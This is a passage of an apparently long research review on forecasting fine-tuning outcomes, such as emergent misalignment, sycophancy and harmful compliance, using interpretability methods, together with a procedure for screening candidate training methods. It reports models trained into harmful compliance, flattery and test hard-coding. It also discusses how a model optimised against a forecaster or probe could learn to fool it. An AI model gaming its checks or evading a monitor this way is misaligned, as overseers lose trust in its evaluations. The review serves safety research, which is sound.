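The researchers then audited the GPT-4.1 versions with Petri, a tool in which one language model converses with the model under test and another rates how concerning the tested model's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. Over 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns, the average rating was 2.82 for the original model, 2.95 after training on all the examples and 2.91 after training on the filtered ones. The difference of 0.04 between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance. In audits of up to 10 turns, filtering showed no benefit.

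Training on the unfiltered data had added only 0.13 to the rating, so filtering had little harm to prevent. The audit also tested the filtering rather than the forecasts. A direct test of the forecasts would check whether the failures with high forecast probabilities are the ones that become more common in open-ended conversations.

### The starting rate is not a test of injection

The starting rate alone had an AUROC of 0.410, worse than random guessing. Chen and colleagues cite this figure when discussing the dataset-injection method of Wang and colleagues, and call the starting rate the closest equivalent they could run without access to activations. However, the figure doesn't measure how well injection forecasts. The starting rate is the same for every dataset, because researchers measure it before the model has any contact with the data, while injection forecasts from how the data changes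 that rate. In the Reagan example, the starting rate corresponds to the 9.4% before any injection.

A low score also comes partly from defining emergence as the rise in a failure. For a given failure, a model that already picks many misaligned answers tends to show a smaller rise.

The researchers say they couldn't test injection because it needs activations, which aren't available for proprietary models. But 12 of their 17 models have open weights, including four of the five in the test set, so another team could run injection on most of the benchmark.

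### Predicting which subjects will suffer

Fine-tuning on one subject often makes a model worse at others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, try to predict which subjects will change most. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the model's activations into features.

First, they put two worked examples from the training data into the prompt before each training question and find the 100 features that change most. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 of these were also among the 100 features that fine-tuning on the same mathematics data changed most. Next, they put five worked examples from another subject, such as law, before questions on that subject. The transferability score is

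S = average over questions of Σ_j (f_j,with − f_j,without)²,

where f_j is the value of feature j with or without the worked examples, and the sum covers the 100 features from the first step. Suppose there are only two features. If examples change them from (1, 2) to (3, 2) on an engineering question, that question contributes 4. If they change them from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1) on a law question, it contributes 0.25. The method would predict a larger change in engineering.

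Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 817 mathematics problems and tested them on the subjects in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The correlation between the score and the size of the change was above 0.75 for all three models. For Qwen, it was 0.77 after training on code and 0.71 after training on health dialogues.

The mathematics correlations are probably too high because the researchers calculated them using only the subjects that had changed most and least, and the subjects in between are the hardest to rank. The score also predicts only the size of a change, not whether it is an improvement. This mattered little here because nearly every subject got worse.

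The method intervenes on the model's input by adding examples, but doesn't edit its activations. The researchers also tried to predict the changes by applying a trained probe to the model's ordinary activations, and found no meaningful correlation. The added examples may therefore reveal something that passive measurement misses, although the two methods differ in other ways.

The score did poorly when Qwen was trained with GRPO instead. Replacing the 100 predicted features with the 100 that GRPO actually changed made it work well again, so the weak step was predicting those features. A developer can't make this replacement before training.

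### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Preference data make it easier to predict what a model will learn, because each pair shows what training will favour and discourage. *Anatomy of Post-Training* describes Goodfire's method for making these predictions, which Goodfire calls predictive data debugging.

The method groups related SAE features and sorts the preference pairs by topic. For each topic, it measures how much more often a group of features appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones. For example, if refusal features appear in 20 preferred answers and 70 rejected ones across 100 pairs about crime fiction, the difference is (20 − 70)/100 = −0.5. If the difference is −0.1 in the rest of the dataset, the method subtracts this to get −0.4 and predicts that training will reduce refusals on crime fiction. The subtraction removes patterns common to the whole dataset, such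 as preferred answers being longer.

The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and about 260,000 pairs from Dolci. They trained the model with DPO, had it answer Dolci prompts before and after training, and compared the change in its features with the predictions, which gave an R² of 0.9. A second version, which looks for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, had a lower R² of 0.58, probably because many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data.

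An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and it measures how well the method predicts changes in features rather than in behaviour. The prompts also came from the training dataset, so we can't tell from the score how well the method predicts behaviour on other prompts.

The evidence about behaviour is encouraging but less systematic. As predicted, training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, give links to sensitive resources (nearly all of them invented) and flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions. General tests of sycophancy had shown little change, so a developer relying on them would have missed the flattery. However, *Anatomy of Post-Training* checked behaviours chosen from the strongest predictions and doesn't report how often such predictions are false alarms. Knowing about a problem also didn't guarantee a fix. When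 the researchers changed the training, only one of four behaviours tied to particular prompts fell by a statistically significant amount. That was the invented links, which were reduced but not eliminated.

Goodfire argues that its method works better than asking a language model to read the data, because the language model has to guess what the model being trained will learn, while the features can be measured. That is plausible, but no language model reading the data was scored on the same predictions.

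Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* makes such a comparison, though to find the cause of a known problem. DPO had made OLMo 2 7B more likely to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. The researchers ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by their likely contribution to this behaviour, using a probe, a language model judge and a gradient-based method separately. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs and trained again. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe cut the behaviour by 63%, more than either other method achieved, though the other methods did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Ranking the data took about 12 hours on an H100 graphics card with the probe and 128 hours with gradients.

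The probe is built from the difference between the original and trained models' answers, so it can't forecast the first training run. But the study's design would also work for testing forecasts, because each method ranks the same data and retraining shows which ranking was best.

### Predicting which questions will go wrong

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a different Zhang team (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used activations to predict how badly a misaligned model would answer particular questions. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on risky financial advice or insecure code. For each test question, they recorded the activation in the model before fine-tuning and measured how far it pointed along each of 150 random directions. A linear model then used the squares of these measurements to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be,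 on a scale from 0 to 100.

On questions left out of the fit, R² was between 0.22 and 0.52. In the best case, the typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for always predicting the average. The harmlessness of the base model's own answers predicted the later scores less well, with an average correlation of about 0.30 (an R² of 0.09).

However, the researchers had to fit the linear model to scores from the fine-tuned model, so they only predicted that model's scores on new questions. A developer could use the method to decide which questions to test first, but not to decide whether to train. To make it a forecast, someone would have to fit it on one training run and test it on another with a different dataset, which the researchers don't report doing.

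### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would score interventions and other forecasting methods on the same training runs, with the same definition of success. Researchers would fix every forecast in advance and choose settings such as injection strength on separate runs. The other methods should include the four-signal regression and results from a weaker model, since a team that can edit activations can also use those. The most useful test would add the intervention's result to the regression as a fifth signal and check whether the forecasts improve, especially for different models trained on the same data.

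The datasets would also have to include both flaws that a reader can find and flaws that a reader can't. The flaws in the datasets that Chen and colleagues built to cause failures are subtle but visible in the text. A reader can find almost nothing wrong in the Reagan data, so an injection test has a better chance of beating a reader there.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues scored injection against other methods on the same trained models, but those methods were weak. Their panda results hint that injection could help forecast how models will differ. It correctly predicted that the bias would rise most in Qwen2.5-32B, less in Qwen3-14B and hardly at all in Gemma, whereas a method that used only the dataset would have made the same forecast for all three. But injection could have ordered three models correctly by chance, and it got the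 order wrong for New York.

The layer experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues come close to a direct comparison, and their results were unfavourable to steering. When the researchers trained only three neighbouring layers at a time, unsafe behaviour usually spread less to other fields if those layers were late in the model. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. But when they steered Qwen2.5-14B towards unsafe answers one layer at a time, steering worked best in the middle layers and its slope didn't fall with depth. A developer who used steering to choose which layers to train would therefore have missed the pattern. The steering vectors also came from a model that had already been fine-tuned, so even a favourable result would have recovered the effect of training after the fact rather than forecast it.

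Model editing, where each trial takes seconds, has had a fairer test from Hase and colleagues, which causal tracing failed.

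## Screening candidate methods before training: procedure, scoring and cost

Nobody has published a fair comparison of inference-time tests with other ways of forecasting fine-tuning results, so a team that wants to screen candidate methods has to measure how well the screen works for its own decision. Measuring this takes training runs, so it makes most sense for a team that will face similar decisions many times.

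### Fix the forecast before training

The team should begin by writing down the decision that the screen will inform. For the team with ten inoculation prompts, the decision is which three to use in LoRA training on this dataset so that the model solves as many exercises as possible without hard-coding. A vaguer statement makes it easy to use the screen for a decision it isn't suited to. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) gives an example with three robot control policies and three tasks. One simulator ranks the policies correctly on every task but gets the sizes of the differences wrong, so the policy with the highest average score in simulation is really the worst overall. The simulator can be used to choose the best policy for each task, but not to choose one policy for all three. Similarly, a screen that ranks prompts correctly for each behaviour could still pick the wrong prompt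 to use against several behaviours at once.

Next, the team chooses a diagnostic that matches the training run in its input, target and objective. The test prompts should resemble the training prompts, and the measured behaviour should be the one that matters. For example, prompts that elicited praise mostly failed to prevent agreement with wrong answers. The objective matters because the same steering result preceded both a DPO run that worked and GRPO runs that didn't. The team should also check the diagnostic itself, for example by testing a range of doses and using controls of equal size. Otherwise, a poor vector may lead the team to reject a good method.

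The team then fixes the settings, the prediction and the threshold for a pass. If it instead tried 20 settings of a useless diagnostic on ten finished runs, and the settings gave independent results, the best of the 20 correlations would average about 0.6 by chance. Wichers and colleagues found roughly that correlation for real prompts in two of their experimental settings. Different settings of one diagnostic usually give similar results, so the inflation would be smaller, but the team couldn't tell how much smaller. Chen and colleagues, who built AlignmentForecastBench, avoided this problem by choosing their cutoff on validation cases kept separate from the test.

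*Anatomy of Post-Training* includes a stability check that needs no training. The check computes each prediction separately on two halves of the dataset and keeps it only if both halves give the same sign. This removes predictions that depend on a few examples, although a stable prediction can still be wrong.

### Train some of the candidates the screen rejects

The team calibrates the screen by comparing its predictions with the results of a set of training runs. The set needs to include some candidates that the screen rejected. If the team trains only those that pass, it learns how often a pass is right but not how many good candidates the screen rejects.

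Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the people biopsied, the scan was abnormal in 50 of the 55 with cancer, a sensitivity of 91%, and normal in 35 of the 60 without cancer, a specificity of 58%. But each person biopsied after a normal scan represents ten people with normal scans, and correcting for this gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%.

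Suppose 20 of 100 candidate training methods work, and the screen has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7. It passes 40 candidates: 16 of the 20 that work and 24 of the 80 that don't. The 60 it rejects include four that would have worked.

A team that trains all 40 passes and ten randomly chosen rejects has a 47% chance of finding no good candidate among the ten, in which case it would estimate the sensitivity at 100%. If one of the ten works, it represents six good candidates among all the rejects, and the estimate is 16/22, or 73%. If two work, the estimate falls to 57%. Training 30 rejects instead of ten reduces the chance of finding none to under 6%. The estimate in Cronin and Vickers's example is just as unstable. Finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 people biopsied after normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%.

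The team should choose at random which rejected candidates to train, because the correction assumes that only the screen's result affects which candidates get a training run. If researchers train the rejects they suspect will work, they will probably find more successes than is typical among rejects and underrate the screen.

With few candidates, the simplest approach is to train on all of them. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 candidate datasets to test whether results from small models could predict which pretraining dataset is best for a larger one. Researchers had often trained the large model only on the dataset they chose, so they couldn't know whether a rejected one would have worked better.

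Magnusson and colleagues also trained each of their largest models three times with different random seeds, because the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds could reach two percentage points. This noise makes a good screen look less accurate than it is. If seeds contribute as much variance as real differences between candidates, even a perfect screen has a correlation of only 0.71 with the results of single runs. Averaging three runs per candidate raises the correlation to 0.87.

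The number of runs the team needs depends on how complicated the forecaster is. The regression that Chen and colleagues fitted improved quickly at first and levelled off at about 1,000 labelled cases. One fine-tuning run labels 16 failures, so 1,000 cases take at least 63 runs. Ranking candidates by a single number requires less fitting, but a small calibration set still limits what the team can guarantee. Viola proves that a 95% bound on the loss from a choice that includes one new candidate can be informative every time only if the calibration set has at least 19 candidates.

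### Score it on new cases and against a baseline

The next step is to score the screen on methods, models and datasets that weren't used to set it up. For the team with ten prompts, holding out individual prompts wouldn't be enough if some of the prompts are near-copies of each other. If the team also plans to screen steering vectors, it should test the screen on them.

A score should also be compared with a trivial baseline. Viola recalls that John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts were 96.6% correct, but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct. For yes-or-no forecasts, Chen and colleagues used baselines such as always answering "no" and taking a majority vote of other models trained on the same dataset. For a ranking, the obvious baseline is a random choice.

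A small training run is a stronger baseline. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked datasets using models with 150 million parameters, they correctly picked the better of two datasets for a model with a billion parameters about 80% of the time. If scores and results are both normally distributed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81, while a correlation of 0.57 gets 69% of pairs right. The number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size, so the small run used about 0.15², or 2%, of the larger run's compute. These results concern pretraining data, and small models may rank inoculation prompts less well. Still, an intervention that uses 20% of a full run's compute should have to predict results better than a smaller run of the same training.

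The correlation alone doesn't tell a team how much it could lose. Suppose five of ten candidates work perfectly and five fail completely. A screen gives a low score to four of the failures and the same high score to the other six candidates. Its correlation with the results is 0.82, but the team may still pick the fifth failure. Viola shows that when a reader knows only the correlation and that there were ten candidates, any value of 0.853 or below guarantees nothing. The 0.90 from the restaurant reviews clears that bar, but the simplest form of Viola's bound,

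√(K(1 − r²)/2),

where K is the number of candidates, then rules out only losses above 97% of the possible range. This is a worst case, and Viola notes that it includes patterns of error no real test would produce. A team should therefore report what it would actually have lost by following the screen in the calibration runs, along with the correlation.

Finally, the team decides whether to rely on the screen, using a standard it set before the calibration runs. Without a standard set in advance, a team that has spent compute on those runs will be inclined to find some use for the result. A screen can also be reliable enough for some decisions but not others. In the sycophancy experiments, for instance, elicitation strength was good enough to discard the weakest prompts but not to choose among the rest.

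### What a screen gains and costs

If diagnostic scores and training outcomes are jointly normal, the best of ten candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. Picking the candidate with the highest diagnostic score gains 1.54r standard deviations on average, where r is the correlation between score and outcome. That is 0.88 at r = 0.57 and 1.39 at r = 0.90. A team that trains the three highest-scoring candidates and keeps the best will gain more on average than one that trains only the top candidate.

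| Correlation r | Gain from training only the top candidate | Gain from training the top three and keeping the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.16 |
| 0.57 | 0.88 | 1.35 |
| 0.90 | 1.39 | 1.51 |

(Gains are in standard deviations above an average candidate. The last column is approximate and assumes that tests after training identify the best of the three.)

Now suppose that screening a candidate takes 0.2 times the compute of a training run, as injecting a dataset's average activation roughly does. Screening ten candidates and training three then takes the compute of 2 + 3 = 5 runs, compared with 10 for training them all. But the team could also use five runs to train five random candidates and keep the best, for a gain of 1.16. Screening does better than this only if r is above about 0.33. The interval for r on the hard-coding prompts includes values well below and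 well above that, so those data are too imprecise to show whether screening them was worth the compute. Training only the top candidate is even harder to justify. At r = 0.57, this takes the compute of three runs, including screening, and gains 0.88, while training three random candidates gains 0.85.

More generally, let N be the number of candidates, s the cost of screening each one, k the number trained afterwards and F the setup cost, all in training runs. Screening uses less compute than training everything when

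F + Ns + k < N.

If setup takes no compute, screening ten candidates and training three uses less compute than training all ten when s, the compute needed to screen one candidate, is below 0.7 training runs. At 0.2 per candidate, the total is 2 + 3 = 5 runs. Trying four steering coefficients per candidate, at 0.2 each, raises the total to 8 + 3 = 11 runs, more than training everything. If the team keeps the original screen but adds a judge model whose grading takes 0.1 per candidate, the total is 6. An early predictor like the one Fan and colleagues trained reduces the compute needed for a sweep but adds to the compute needed for setup.

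Calibration probably takes more compute than any other setup step. If it takes 20 training runs and each later decision saves five, the team recovers that compute after four decisions. The team may need fewer decisions if it can use some of the models from the calibration runs.

In robotics, the savings from screening can vary widely. Viola calculated how many real-world trials teams could avoid by screening policies in a simulator, while keeping a 95% chance of choosing one within five percentage points of the best. The savings ranged from 21% to 100% in seven comparisons and were zero in an eighth. These figures assume that the published success rates are exact, but the rates come from too few trials to justify that.

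### When losing a good method costs more than a wasted run

Screening saves compute but rejects some methods that work, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much a working method is worth. In the example with 100 candidates, if each working method is worth V training runs to the team, training everything gives a net value of 20V − 100. Screening uses as much compute as 20 training runs and leads to 40 more, so its net value is 16V − 60. It is better than training nothing when V is above 3.75, and better than training everything when V is below 10. If V is 15, the four working methods lost to screening are worth 60 runs, while screening saves only 40.

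This calculation assumes that each working method is equally useful and different from the others. If the team needs only one, wrongly rejecting four of 20 hardly matters. Wrong rejections matter much more when few candidates work. If only two of the 100 candidates work and the screen's errors are independent, the chance of rejecting at least one of the two is 36%. About 31 candidates would pass, of which only one or two would work on average.

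The screen's errors may also be concentrated in one kind of candidate. A screen that needs a prompt to elicit the unwanted trait would have rejected steering during training for both the cipher and hate speech, although steering worked in both cases. Running training with a few randomly chosen rejected methods in every round protects against this and keeps the estimate of the screen's sensitivity up to date.

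One way to cut costs is to put an even less expensive screen in front of the first. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, model this for drug discovery, where candidates go through a series of increasingly expensive tests. After each test, the ratio of good to bad candidates is

ratio after = ratio before × (share of good candidates passed / share of bad candidates passed).

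In the example above, the ratio rises from 20/80 = 0.25 to 0.25 × (0.8/0.3) = 0.67, or 16 to 24. A second test can raise it further but also rejects more good candidates. In one simulation, a tenth of candidates were good and a tenth passed each test. Each success found required 14 candidates with a single test that had a correlation of 0.9, and 70 with three successive tests that each had a correlation of 0.6.

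Adding a test can lower the share of passing candidates that work if it correlates strongly with the earlier test but weakly with the final result. Scannell and Bosley warn that drug developers usually check a test only against the next one in the series. Using Billa's logit-lens score to screen methods before steering would risk the same mistake. The score predicts how well steering works, with rank correlations up to 0.91, but nobody has measured how well it predicts training results. If steering had a correlation of 0.57 with training results, and the logit-lens score were related to those results only through steering, the score's correlation with them would be about 0.91 × 0.57 = 0.52.

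They also found that when one candidate in a hundred or fewer would succeed, raising the correlation by 0.1 usually increased the share of passing candidates that work by more than testing ten times as many candidates did. A team that can generate thousands of prompts may therefore gain more from improving the test than from testing more prompts.

### Testing the models that pass

A candidate that passes still needs a full evaluation after training, since 24 of the 40 candidates that pass in the example don't work. Even a correct forecast covers only the behaviour it was about. Later training can also undo a change, which is why Glass and colleagues recommend validating steering edits again after further training.

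Goodfire argues that predicting the result of training is useful even when a developer could train the model and test it, because predictions can reveal behaviours nobody would have thought to test for. In the Dolci preference data, Goodfire found a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals, and after DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. The break-even rule doesn't count this benefit. Developers have reason to use the screen's output to add tests after training, but they still need to run the usual ones, since the predictions could miss something.

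### Optimising candidates against the screen

A team that uses a screen repeatedly will be tempted to revise its candidates until they pass. The screen's accuracy was measured on candidates that had not been revised this way, so the estimate may no longer hold. If the team generates 1,000 prompts and keeps the one that elicits the most cheating, and scores are normally distributed, that prompt would score about 3.2 standard deviations above average. At r = 0.57, the expected gain would be 1.8 standard deviations. But a prompt this extreme is also more likely to keep the model from learning the Python skills the team wants.

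The data-cleaning system from Chen and colleagues has a similar weakness. It removes examples until no forecast exceeds the level for harmless data, so the final dataset is guaranteed to pass, and passing is no longer independent evidence that the data are safe. Chen and colleagues also suggest using the forecaster as a reward for a model that writes training data. This would optimize against the forecaster much more strongly, because the model could learn to write harmful data that the forecaster scores as safe.

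There is some evidence that a measure can remain useful when a model is optimised against it. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* reports using a hallucination probe as a reward in reinforcement learning, with the probe reading a frozen copy of the model. The method kept working over billions of tokens, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The paper acknowledges that a model can learn to fool a probe if developers train against it naively. This is the company's account of its own method, and it concerns one kind of probe. Goodfire also suggests using different interpretability tools for training and testing. A team screening candidate methods could likewise keep a second diagnostic that nobody optimises against, and run the training for some of the candidates tuned on the first diagnostic to check whether it still works.

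### Screens in laboratory practice

No laboratory appears to have published a case of using steering, patching or ablation to choose which fine-tuning runs to carry out and reported how often its choices were right. Researchers do choose inoculation prompts by how strongly they elicit the target behavior, and layers by causal tracing, but they make these choices within a study and usually don't run training for the options they reject.

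Goodfire comes closest, as it is building its predictions from preference data into Silico, a commercial platform for designing models, and offers early access. But the method doesn't intervene on the model. To test it, the researchers added mentions of goblins to some of the training answers, which made the trained model mention goblins in about half of its responses. The method found the planted behaviour in the data, and changing either the data or the training removed the behaviour.

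Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire predicted changes in behaviour and traced a loss of safety to individual examples. But Ai2 had already released the dataset, Dolci, and trained its own models on it, so the case doesn't show a laboratory using the predictions to approve or cancel a run.

According to Magnusson and colleagues, developers commonly choose pretraining data by training small models and comparing them. Laboratories may also use inference-time screens without publishing the results, but other teams can't rely on those screens unless they know how many good candidates the screens reject.
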